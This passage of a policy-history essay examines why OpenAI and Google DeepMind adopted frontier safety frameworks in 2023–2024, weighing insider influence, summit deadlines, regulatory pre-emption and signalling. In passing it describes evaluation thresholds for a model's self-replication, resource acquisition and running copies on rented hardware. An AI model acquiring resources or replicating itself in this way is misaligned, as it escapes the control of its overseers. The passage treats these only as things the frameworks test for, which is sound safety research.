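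OpenAI's framework lists no authors. Madry's team was responsible for it, but in an early December talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) said that the whole company had helped shape the section on governance. The advisory group established by the framework would include people from product and research as well as from the safety teams. Safety staff therefore probably wrote most of the technical content, while a wider group negotiated the rules on who makes decisions.

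Madry divided OpenAI's safety work by the source of the danger. Safety Systems dealt with people misusing the company's current products, Superalignment dealt with AI systems that might themselves do harm, and Preparedness would track how much damage people could do with AI as it improved. He was interested in "merely catastrophic" risks as well as threats to humanity's survival, and he wanted to replace elaborate scenarios with measurements. Someone could hold these views without sharing the founders' long-standing fear of superintelligence, so the framework is weak evidence that this fear led to it.

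### The board crisis and the first version

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, three weeks after the company announced the team. He returned within five days, and most of the directors left the board, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove him. Inquirer's *OpenAI unveils AI risk assessment guidelines* cites American media reports that directors had criticised Altman for favouring speed even when it meant avoiding questions about risk. The board said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it, so a dispute over safety may have been only part of the reason for his dismissal.

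OpenAI had announced its policy before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have given it the idea, but it may have affected who would make the final decisions. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a Senate forum on 6 December, lists the framework's five main parts in nearly their final form. It describes an internal advisory body that would inform safety decisions, but does not mention the board of directors. In his talk that month, Mądry said his team would report to the advisory body and the company's leadership.

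In the version OpenAI published on 18 December, the directors also receive the monthly reports and can reverse a decision by the chief executive. OpenAI may have added these powers late, in response to the crisis, or Madry may have left them out of two short summaries. Drafts from October and November would show which.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the board's new power because it gave directors an option other than firing the chief executive, but he worried that nobody below them had a veto. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post from the day the framework was published, also praised the provisions for the board, since AI companies rarely promise their boards specific information or powers.

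Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that day-to-day decisions remained with Altman, the chief executive. He or someone he chose would also appoint the advisory group and could act without consulting it. The framework does not identify who approved it, whereas Anthropic had announced that its board approved its policy. Altman most likely approved OpenAI's framework, given the authority it assigns to the chief executive.

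If so, Altman let the plan go ahead less than four weeks after defeating directors who had reportedly thought him too hasty. This suggests the plan did not depend on those directors, but it doesn't show that he would have approved it in a quieter year. After the crisis, reporters and staff wanted to know whether OpenAI still took safety seriously, which gave him an unusually strong reason to publish something that answered them.

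### Google DeepMind's earlier work

Google DeepMind's safety researchers had a more visible head start. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The co-authors included Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. The paper proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities, and for any tendency to use them harmfully, and use the results in decisions about training, release and security.

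As a rule of thumb, developers were to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They would then need very strong controls before releasing it. This is close to an if-then commitment, but it was a recommendation from researchers to their industry and did not bind Google or anyone else.

The same people later worked on the company's policy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* credits eight people with developing it, seven with leading the work and 26 with contributing. At least eight of these 41 had written the 2023 paper:

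- Lewis Ho and Sebastian Farquhar helped develop the framework.
- Allan Dafoe was one of its leaders.
- Shevlane, Mary Phuong, Will Hawkins, Iason Gabriel and Vijay Bolina contributed.

The framework also repeats wording from the paper's announcement. Google DeepMind had announced the paper as an "early warning system" for new AI risks, and the framework relies on "early warning evaluations" and links to that announcement. Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, reported that the company had been working on such systems for more than a year. According to Dragan and colleagues, its Frontier Safety Team had also built a set of tests and tried them on the company's best models before coordinating the framework. The team's paper on those tests explored ways to measure how close a model was to succeeding at a task it still failed, and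 included forecasts of future abilities.

Some of these people had studied AI's dangers for years. Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, and Rohin Shah, another of the framework's developers, started a newsletter about alignment research in 2018. Their careers are better evidence that concern about these dangers predated ChatGPT than the statements Google DeepMind's leaders signed in 2023.

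The framework's credits list Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the laboratory's founders, among the seven leaders. They list Kent Walker and James Manyika, two senior executives from the parent company, among the contributors. It is therefore unlikely that the safety team published the framework without support from the founders and at least some attention from Google, although the credits don't record who approved it and executives are sometimes thanked out of courtesy.

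### What the texts share

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes OpenAI's framework as structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline of a Responsible Scaling Policy. The similarity could have several explanations, such as copying or a shared source. The details of the two documents are more useful than their overall structure for distinguishing between these explanations.

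| Feature | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | At least every twofold rise in effective compute | Every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Margin for warning | About sixfold | Forecasts, with no fixed margin | Sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning |
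| Self-replication | Early signs raise the safety level | "Critical" if the model can survive and replicate with little instruction | A threshold if the model can acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware |
| If safeguards are late | Pause, then resume if a better test clears the model | Stop developing a model that still scores "critical" | Pause, or add measures such as more precise tests |
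| Credits | ARC Evals and Christiano | Other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies | METR, with a footnote to the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI |

Self-replication most likely came from ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 for it before any of the policies existed. The May 2023 paper also included it, along with persuasion and the ability to develop AI. OpenAI made persuasion one of its four categories, and Google DeepMind set two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's first policy had no separate threshold for persuasion or AI research, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not have copied these dangers from it. Their own staff had helped to describe them months earlier.

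The testing schedule is the best sign that Google DeepMind borrowed from Anthropic. Both companies tied their tests to a multiple of effective compute and to a three-month interval, and both used a sixfold margin. This combination is less likely to be a coincidence than the use of effective compute alone, which two teams could have chosen independently because it is a natural measure of training progress. METR advised both companies and could have passed the combination on. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for this kind of policy.

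### Whether rivals imitated Anthropic

Amodei has claimed that Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt their policies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic was first and that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit". Anthropic made a narrower claim in February 2026, writing that its policy had encouraged others and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months".

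OpenAI published its framework 90 days after Anthropic did, which fits the claim. Google DeepMind took 241 days, or nearly eight months, which is longer than "a few" months usually means. "All" is also too strong, because Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no comparable policy by then. The order of publication is weak evidence that the later companies imitated Anthropic, because ARC Evals published its proposal only a week after Anthropic's policy, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks came after both.

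When Anthropic's founders made a similar claim in their recorded conversation, listeners objected that Anthropic was not the reason its rivals had started dangerous-capability evaluations. One cited Google DeepMind's May 2023 paper. That paper and OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 support the objection. Anthropic contributed to the shared work, since Clark co-wrote the paper, but did not lead it.

The objection is weaker against the claim about policies. Before September 2023, neither rival had published a promise to stop training or withhold a model if a test found a certain ability. A company can run tests for years without making such a promise, because the tests themselves barely restrict what it can do. Anthropic showed that a leading developer could make the promise publicly and keep selling its products. This could have helped safety staff elsewhere, who no longer had to persuade their executives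 to go first.

Imitation could plausibly have worked that way, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI's acknowledgement links to ARC Evals' proposal, and Google DeepMind cites Anthropic as one of four sources in a footnote. Neither company credits Anthropic with persuading it. A message in which a safety employee used Anthropic's policy as an argument to an executive would be much better evidence than either company's citations. If such messages exist, they would strengthen the case that insiders caused the scaling policies, because insiders at Anthropic had largely produced its policy.

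Executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have imitated Anthropic for competitive reasons, wanting to look at least as careful. Either this motive or the influence of safety staff would lead a company to publish soon after its rival, so the dates can't distinguish between them.

### Whether governments set the deadlines

The British government's summit seems to explain the timing of OpenAI's announcement better than it explains the framework itself. OpenAI described its plan the day before the government published the safety policies it had requested from leading developers, so the summit very likely determined the date. It may also have led OpenAI to promise a policy publicly before finishing one, which would have made the plan harder to drop.

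However, the framework came out more than six weeks after the summit, when no comparable government deadline was near. Madry's team may have released it then because it was finished. Earlier in December, Madry had told an audience that the team was putting on the "finishing touches". The crisis could have delayed the work by distracting everyone, or hastened it by giving Altman a reason to reassure people. No public evidence shows which effect was larger.

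Google DeepMind's timing looks much more like a response to a deadline. It published its framework on a Friday, and the Seoul summit opened the following Tuesday. Albergotti reported that the company would discuss the framework there. The forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* expressed hope that the company had rushed to publish before Seoul and would soon share something stronger. This was an outsider's guess, but parts of the framework support it.

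The first version of Google DeepMind's framework set seven capability thresholds and described several levels of security and control over release, but it did not say which level each threshold required. The company planned to match levels to thresholds later, as it learned more about the risks. It also left open whether to add chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, which its existing tests already covered.

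The gaps and the date together make it likely that the summit brought publication forward, although a company that wanted to avoid binding itself might have left the same gaps. The summit probably sped up publication by months rather than years, because the tests already existed and the team had been preparing for a framework of this kind. British officials had asked about responsible capability scaling the previous September, but their request alone had not led to a framework by the first summit.

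These dates are evidence against the strong version of the claim about insiders, which is that all three companies would have published at about the same time without the surge. Google DeepMind's framework could still have appeared by the end of 2024 without a summit. OpenAI's might have too, but the argument for that depends more on Altman.

### Which questions insiders answer

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
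|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea? | Mostly insiders: its own staff proposed the tests, and ARC Evals developed the conditional promise | Mostly insiders: its researchers developed the tests with colleagues elsewhere, and METR advised on the policy |
| Who wrote the text? | Insiders, with other departments shaping the governance rules | Insiders, including at least two developers who had co-written the 2023 paper |
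| Who approved it, and why? | Probably Altman, for unknown reasons | Probably the founders with Google's consent, for unknown reasons |
| Why did it come out then? | The summit explains the October announcement; the December date is unclear | The Seoul summit, most likely |
| Why follow other companies? | Partly ARC Evals' proposal, perhaps also Anthropic's example | Partly METR's advice and Anthropic's example, with governments asking for the same thing |

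The case that insiders were responsible for the frameworks' approval is somewhat stronger at Google DeepMind than at OpenAI. Legg had warned about AI since 2011, and Google DeepMind's framework lists him and Hassabis as leaders of the work. But they answered to Google, which had to consider its own businesses and regulators. Altman had fewer people above him, especially after November 2023, so his reasons matter more, but his record is mixed. He wrote about safeguards at a "checkpoint" in 2015, then ran OpenAI for years without publishing such a checkpoint.

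## Public attention as leverage for safety staff

One explanation for OpenAI's long delay is that safety staff had a plan by 2023 but lacked the power to get it approved until public attention surged. On this view, either the staff or the attention alone would have had much less effect.

### How attention could give staff power

Suppose a hospital pharmacist has written a rule that two people must check every dose of a dangerous drug. The director has nothing against the rule, but it would slow the wards down, and nobody outside the hospital has asked about doses. Then newspapers report a fatal overdose in another city, and the health minister writes to every hospital to ask how it prevents such mistakes. The director needs an answer within weeks and can use the rule the pharmacist has already written.

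Outside concern puts pressure on AI companies to have a safety policy. On 27 October 2023 the British government published a page linking to seven companies' safety policies, so anyone could compare them. Four days later, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, judged that none was close to adequate but that some were importantly better than others. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also compared the companies before the summit and ranked Anthropic first on responsible scaling, according to *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024).

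An event such as a summit also gives executives a fixed date and an audience of ministers for announcing a policy. OpenAI used the British summit this way when it described its planned framework in its submission. Executives who need a policy by a certain date will look for someone who has already worked one out. Safety staff can then offer their plan as the answer to a minister's question, when a year earlier executives would have seen it as slowing the business.

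The campaign for a pause probably helped too, by making a conditional promise look moderate. METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote that its proposal should appeal to both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei placed Anthropic's policy between building as fast as possible and stopping altogether, and said neither extreme made much sense to him. He could hardly have presented the policy as a middle way in early 2022, when there was no prominent campaign for a pause.

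The weakest part of this account is its claim that the director had earlier failed to act. No public record shows leaders at OpenAI or Google DeepMind rejecting or postponing a scaling policy before the surge in public attention. If nobody had proposed one to them, the staff lacked a finished plan rather than the power to get it approved.

### Kingdon's policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon described a similar pattern in the 1980s, in a study of how the American federal government takes up some issues and ignores others. He found that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. Then a crisis or a change of government makes officials receptive for a while, and advocates who have a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem. Kingdon called this opening a policy window.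 It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem or turn to other issues.

Much of 2023 fits his description. The *Annual Report 2023* of GovAI, the research group that Allan Dafoe founded, said that governments and companies now felt pressure to act but were unsure what to do, and that concrete proposals were "in short supply". GovAI exists to supply such proposals, so it had some reason to stress the shortage. Still, ARC Evals was clearly one of the few groups with a specific plan.

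The analogy is weaker in two respects. Kingdon was writing about government, where many people must agree and there is time for only a few issues a year. A chief executive who wants a safety policy can approve one at any time, so a window matters much less at a company whose leader is already convinced. The plan was also less ready than the proposals in Kingdon's account. ARC Evals had described the basic idea in its 2022 job advertisement, but after ChatGPT came out it was still unsure whether to set standards at all. Insiders wrote most of the detail while the window was open, so public attention may have pushed them to finish the plan as well as helping them win support for it.

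### What governments asked for

Companies made promises quickly under pressure from American officials. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how the White House commitments of July 2023 followed hearings in Congress and a meeting with chief executives at the White House on 4 May. The companies agreed about eleven weeks after that meeting, though only to tests without thresholds.

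Britain asked for more. In September, Michelle Donelan's department asked the companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The UK Government noted that many leading companies had already made commitments in six of these areas in July. It listed "responsible capability scaling" separately, and divided it into seven practices:

- assess a model's risks before developing or releasing it, and keep monitoring them;
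- set risk thresholds in advance;
- commit to specific safeguards at each threshold;
- adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and use;
- prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are in place;
- share risk assessments with governments and other AI companies;
- set up internal accountability and outside checks.

Officials wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company would act before its model became dangerous. These suggestions are a fairly complete description of a scaling policy, but the government stressed that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

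It published this guidance on the same day as the companies' answers, more than five weeks after Anthropic released its policy. The details therefore came too late to shape Anthropic's text, but they could have influenced the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published later.

Politicians used similar language that autumn. In mid-September Scott Wiener, a California state senator, announced a bill that would require AI companies to practise "responsible scaling", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Later that month, Donelan said she expected the summit to produce some agreement with companies on "something that we call responsible capability scaling", which she compared to a smoke alarm, according to The Independent's *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’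 at summit*. At the summit she chaired a discussion of the subject. The UK Government's summary described work on company safety policies as urgent and said the policies should be in place "in months, not years".

On 9 November Donelan told the House of Commons that Britain had "secured the publication of the main AI companies' safety policies" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). She had an obvious interest in taking credit. Her claim is plausible for the documents that companies prepared for the summit, but Anthropic had published its scaling policy before her department published anything on the subject.

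Comparing companies provides better evidence for the leverage view. UK Government officials put the same questions to Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By May 2024, the last three had produced policies, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft still had nothing comparable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had staff who had worked on dangerous-capability evaluations or on the conditional promise itself. So a voluntary, fairly gentle government request was not enough by itself. The comparison does not show whether staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have produced policies without the request.

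### Hubinger's appeal for public support

In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had been involved in drafting Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that scaling policies could "live or die right now based on public support". He was addressing people campaigning for a pause in AI development. He welcomed their campaign but thought they had no clear position on when a pause should end. He urged them to demand that companies and governments adopt good scaling policies, which would stop development if a model failed its tests and let development resume once stated conditions were met.

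Hubinger thought that companies could accept a scaling policy more easily than an immediate stop. A stop would cost them revenue they were already earning, while a scaling policy risked only what they might earn from later, more dangerous models. He was still very worried that the plan could fail at any stage, from the first voluntary policies to government rules, and thought that advocacy could help substantially.

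This is good evidence that at least one insider saw public attention as a source of power while the opportunity lasted. It is weaker evidence about how the first policy came about, because Anthropic had already adopted it. Hubinger was concerned with whether other companies and governments would follow, and how strict their rules would be. He also had a reason to stress the value of public support, because he wanted campaigners to work on his cause. Some readers replied that a pause was at least as concrete a demand. Others feared that policymakers would think too highly of voluntary policies, which leads to the charge that the policies diverted effort from regulation.

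### Work that began before the window

The main objection to the leverage view is that insiders started too early to have needed public attention. METR's Chris Painter said in the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that the first version of what his organisation asked of companies dated from early 2023. METR's job advertisement was even older. Anthropic announced its plan eight weeks before the White House meeting.

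The leverage view requires staff to have had a plan before the pressure came, so it would be weakened by evidence that a company had also approved the plan by then. Anthropic's promise in March comes close to such evidence, because it committed the company to the main idea before any government had asked. There was already some public attention by then, and Schuett and colleagues date the shift in British policy towards the most advanced AI to early 2023. But Amodei already wanted the policy, so his staff did not need government pressure to persuade him.

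Anthropic also published its policy six weeks before the summit. A company that mainly wanted publicity might have waited until late October, when the press would be paying more attention. But a company that publishes first can influence what governments ask of its rivals. Donelan made her request in the same month that Anthropic published, but the exact day is not public, so the request may have come before or after the policy. The early date makes it less likely that Anthropic was rushing to meet a deadline, but it does not show that the company was indifferent to the summit.

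The objection is weaker for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff had also started work early on tests and research papers, but neither company had publicly promised a scaling policy before September 2023. The leverage view therefore explains these two companies better than it explains Anthropic.

### Where governments got the idea

The governments' requests are weaker evidence of outside pressure if insiders suggested them. Insiders were certainly involved in California. Wiener's office acknowledged consulting the Alignment Research Center on the bill and quoted Christiano in support. The bill would have required companies to submit plans describing their tests, their responses to warning signs, and the conditions under which adding new abilities would be dangerous. ARC Evals, then part of Christiano's organisation, published a very similar proposal about two weeks later.

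The links in Britain were also close. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) announced on 7 September that Christiano had joined the taskforce's advisory board, whose vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was one of the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit. The taskforce also planned to work closely with ARC Evals to assess risks before the summit. Christiano later commented on a draft of the summit's discussion paper, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023).

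GovAI wrote memos for British policymakers and lent staff to Donelan's department. GovAI's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, and a member of its founding team had left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Garfinkel and Heim drew on a GovAI workshop to set out possible outcomes for the summit in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, a staff member at CLTR, another think tank, described discussing the summit's aims with people inside and outside government.

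The September proposal from METR, then called ARC Evals, contains a more direct hint. It says the team had been consulting "several parties" on scaling policies, and a footnote to that statement cites Wiener, Donelan and Anthropic's blog post. This most naturally suggests that the team had advised all three, though it may only have been showing readers where else the idea had appeared.

None of this proves that insiders wrote the British request. Arvind Narayanan and Sara Hooker, who were not part of the circle around ARC Evals, also reviewed the discussion paper. The government told the UK Parliament it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain. Officials also wanted companies to tell the authorities whenever a model reached a risk threshold, whereas Anthropic's policy mentioned contacting governments only in one narrow emergency, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues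 point out.

The surge in public attention most likely helped safety staff through the government. It made ministers want to act, but they had few experts. According to the taskforce's first progress report, Donelan's department employed just one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI in June 2023. Ministers therefore turned to outside specialists, some of whom already favoured capability thresholds. The government then asked companies for policies with such thresholds, and safety staff could cite the request to their executives. Ministers and safety staff may have been passing on the same advice from Christiano.

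Because of this loop, insiders deserve more credit for what governments asked for, but they were not an independent cause of the policies' approval. Without the surge in public attention, ministers would have had much less reason to seek Christiano's advice, and a chief executive takes a request from an evaluator less seriously than one from a government.

### A quieter 2023

The leverage view implies that scaling policies would have come later if ChatGPT had attracted little public concern, and that the delay would have depended on how much persuading each company's leaders needed. The dates below are rough estimates.

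| Company | What the surge added | Likely first policy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Urgency, and a better chance that governments would copy the policy | Between December 2023 and June 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Summit deadlines, and a reason for Google to agree | 2025, after seeing Anthropic's policy |
| OpenAI | Pressure from public comparison with rivals, and an occasion to announce a plan | 2025 or later, or only a private rule |

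If ministers had not been paying attention, Anthropic would have been the company most likely to publish a scaling policy, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, needed no persuading. He might have spent less time on drafts in mid-2023, which could have delayed the policy by three to nine months. Even with that delay, the policy would have met the deadline in the moderate version of the claim about insiders.

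Google DeepMind had the tests and the researchers, so its delay would have depended mostly on when Google saw a reason to publish. OpenAI's delay is harder to predict because the company already had a private threshold for reviewing releases with Microsoft, which its leaders could have kept using without disclosing it. A long delay would be more likely if records showed that Altman turned down a public version in early 2023, and a much shorter one if they showed that he had approved a draft before the summer.

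The estimates are less certain for a scenario in which ChatGPT never came out, because there would also have been less competition. Anthropic might have kept Claude as a research project for longer, and a company with no public product has less need for rules on release. Its founders would still have wanted limits on training, but they might have felt able to wait until a rival pushed them to move faster.

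## Forestalling regulation and signalling to rivals as motives

Executives could have approved a scaling policy in 2023 even if they thought their safety staff's fears of AI catastrophe were nonsense. They may have wanted to discourage governments from passing a stricter law. This is regulatory pre-emption, which means adopting a voluntary rule to avert, delay or shape a binding one. Or they may have wanted to make their company look more careful than its rivals. This is signalling, which means doing something partly so that other people will draw conclusions from it.

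The motive of forestalling regulation depends heavily on the attention surge, because a company has no need to head off a law that no government is considering. An executive who approved a scaling policy for this purpose would probably not have approved it without the surge. Signalling to rivals depends on the surge much less, because the companies would still have been competing for staff, customers and investment.

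### What pre-emption predicts

Economists have studied how companies pre-empt regulation mostly in polluting industries. In 2000 John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued that companies can avoid regulation by cleaning up just enough that campaigners no longer find it worth lobbying for a law. In their American data, companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. Those cuts were real, so a scaling policy could contain real commitments and still be an attempt to pre-empt regulation.

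The same year, Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a less flattering study of Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Companies faced no real penalty for breaking the code, and members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

A company that wants to pre-empt regulation can be expected to write vague commitments, keep control over changes to them, and lobby against binding versions. The scaling policies fit the first two predictions fairly well. Google DeepMind did not specify which safeguards each threshold required, and Anthropic's board could amend its policy. But people sincerely concerned about safety would also have struggled to write precise rules when the tests were so new, and a company always controls a policy it adopts voluntarily. Lobbying is better evidence of motive,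 because a company that wants limits on AI has less reason to fight a law that would impose them.

### The critics' case

Some of the sharpest criticism of the policies in 2023 came from people who feared an AI catastrophe. Much of it concerned the word "responsible". In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the name implied that companies could scale responsibly and should keep scaling by default. He preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments", which would state when a company would stop scaling and when it would resume. The other speaker agreed that this term was better, but thought it left out the safeguards a company might build to avoid a pause.

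Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, made a more technical objection in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*. He compared the ARC Evals proposal with ISO 31000, an international guideline under which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept and checks whether its actual risk is below that level. A scaling policy has thresholds for what a model can do, but no estimate of how likely a disaster is. American nuclear regulators expect a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage to about one in 10,000 a year. Campos thought "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name than "responsible scaling" if a company could not rule out a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

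He also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which allows a careful company to scale past its own limits if reckless rivals are racing ahead. Any company could claim to be the careful one. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to have each one open with a warning that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, was more worried about policymakers. Replying to Evan Hubinger's essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, he said they might think the companies had a plan, when Anthropic's policy only promised to work out the hardest parts later. He also objected that ARC Evals had made supporters of a moratorium look extreme by presenting its own proposal as a middle way. Respected groups that call a moratorium unrealistic make it less likely, because its chances depend partly on what they say.

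Wasil added that some people thought the policies were a deliberate attempt to dilute the debate, but that he was not yet convinced. The critics were mostly describing the policies' effects, and they offered little direct evidence that the policies were intended to pre-empt regulation. A scaling policy can draw support away from a pause even if everyone who worked on it wanted strict laws.

### The reply from ARC Evals and Christiano

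ARC Evals (now METR) edited its proposal on 26 October 2023, a month after publishing it and a day after Campos posted his critique. It clarified that it did not intend scaling policies to replace regulation, "now or in the future". Readers had also worried that it was presenting a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate one, "if it could be achieved globally and reliably". ARC Evals said its staff held different views on regulation and pauses.

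Barnes's talk of early 2023 is better evidence of what ARC Evals had wanted all along than a text edited under criticism, because people who make such edits may be changing their position or only clarifying it. Barnes hoped that voluntary standards would become compulsory, which someone trying to avert a law would not want, even though her plan to write them before governments got heavily involved sounds a little like pre-emption.

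Christiano was more explicit in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought the risk was large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately, and said he would have "significant reservations" about scaling policies if he expected them to make regulation harder. He expected them to make it easier, by giving governments tested practices to build on and by making it more respectable to demand serious precautions. He also conceded that "responsible" might be the wrong word, because a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold and still leave a 1 per cent chance of extinction, in which case people could reasonably complain that the company was not being responsible.

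One reader replied that this was a recipe for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. California's law later gave some support to both Christiano and the reader. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, which is roughly the path Christiano described, but each company writes its own.

The reply is fairly convincing about the people who designed scaling policies. It does not show why executives adopted them.

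### What the companies did about binding laws

Scott Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, was an early test of whether the companies would accept binding rules. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety plan and follow it. In August 2024, eight months after publishing its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

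In a December 2026 post, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei wrote that all the big companies disliked SB 1047 far more than most legislation, and that a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them became neutral. He said he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, sketching alternative versions, writing most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Those companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic then published a letter of cautious support, and Amodei called the governor.

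OpenAI published a voluntary policy and then opposed a bill that would have made similar duties compulsory, which is what a company trying to forestall regulation would do. Google did the same if Amodei is right about the big companies. Both could still have sincerely objected to the bill's penalties, or to a single state setting the rules.

Anthropic's motive is harder to identify. Its proposed amendments would have narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had happened, and it could have wanted this either to gut the bill or to win enough support to save it. Its letter of support favours the second explanation, because Anthropic could have joined the opposition instead. However, Amodei gave his account more than two years later, while defending himself against a critic, and he is the only source for most of the private negotiations.

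California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that late amendments also narrowed its protection for whistleblowers. Amodei says that Anthropic had drafted a stronger version, and that the bill's authors compromised so that at least one other large AI company could be neutral.

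That year Congress was also considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Amodei argued against the freeze in public, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported, and wanted a national transparency standard instead. A company whose main aim was to avoid regulation should have welcomed the freeze.

#### The leaked federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for much stricter rules. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for catastrophic risks. Penalties would be tied to a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026), and state rules would stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous.

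Four months later, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could have blocked a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

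Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that passing Anthropic's draft bill could forestall stronger regulation. Critics had made the same charge against scaling policies in 2023. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei later admitted it had been too broad.

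He defended making officials go to court. In his experience, an agency may become careless about what it approves if it can block models at will, and having to justify its decisions forces it to be rigorous. He may be right, but the requirement also benefits companies that sell models.

#### When supporting regulation is strategic

A company can also support regulation for selfish reasons. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs the leading AI companies to keep their effective oligopoly. A law that requires expensive tests costs less for a company that already runs them. Amodei says he read up on the economics of regulatory capture while working on SB 1047, and concluded that it happens in some industries but that critics were misapplying the idea to AI.

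Anthropic has also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. We would expect this if Anthropic sincerely wanted oversight, but also if it wanted to burden its rivals.

Most of this happened after 2023, when Anthropic was larger and had more to lose, so it is an imperfect guide to why the company adopted its first policy. In Senate testimony eight weeks before Anthropic published that policy, Amodei asked Congress for mandatory tests, which is more compatible with wanting to shape a law than with wanting to avert one.

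### The race to the top and the cost of a signal

Anthropic's race to the top depends on making it harder for rivals to justify not adopting safeguards. If one company adopts a safeguard and still succeeds commercially, its rivals can no longer call the safeguard impractical, and their staff, customers and regulators may ask why they have not adopted it too. Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that Anthropic aimed "to lead by example". According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he added in October 2026 that the strategy works only if the company is at the frontier. This gives Anthropic a safety argument for building the most powerful models, which it also has commercial reasons to build.

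ARC Evals hoped that adopting a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" of whether a developer would notice danger and respond to it. In the standard economic theory of signalling, which Michael Spence set out in 1973, a signal is reliable only if sending it falsely takes more money or effort than sending it truthfully.

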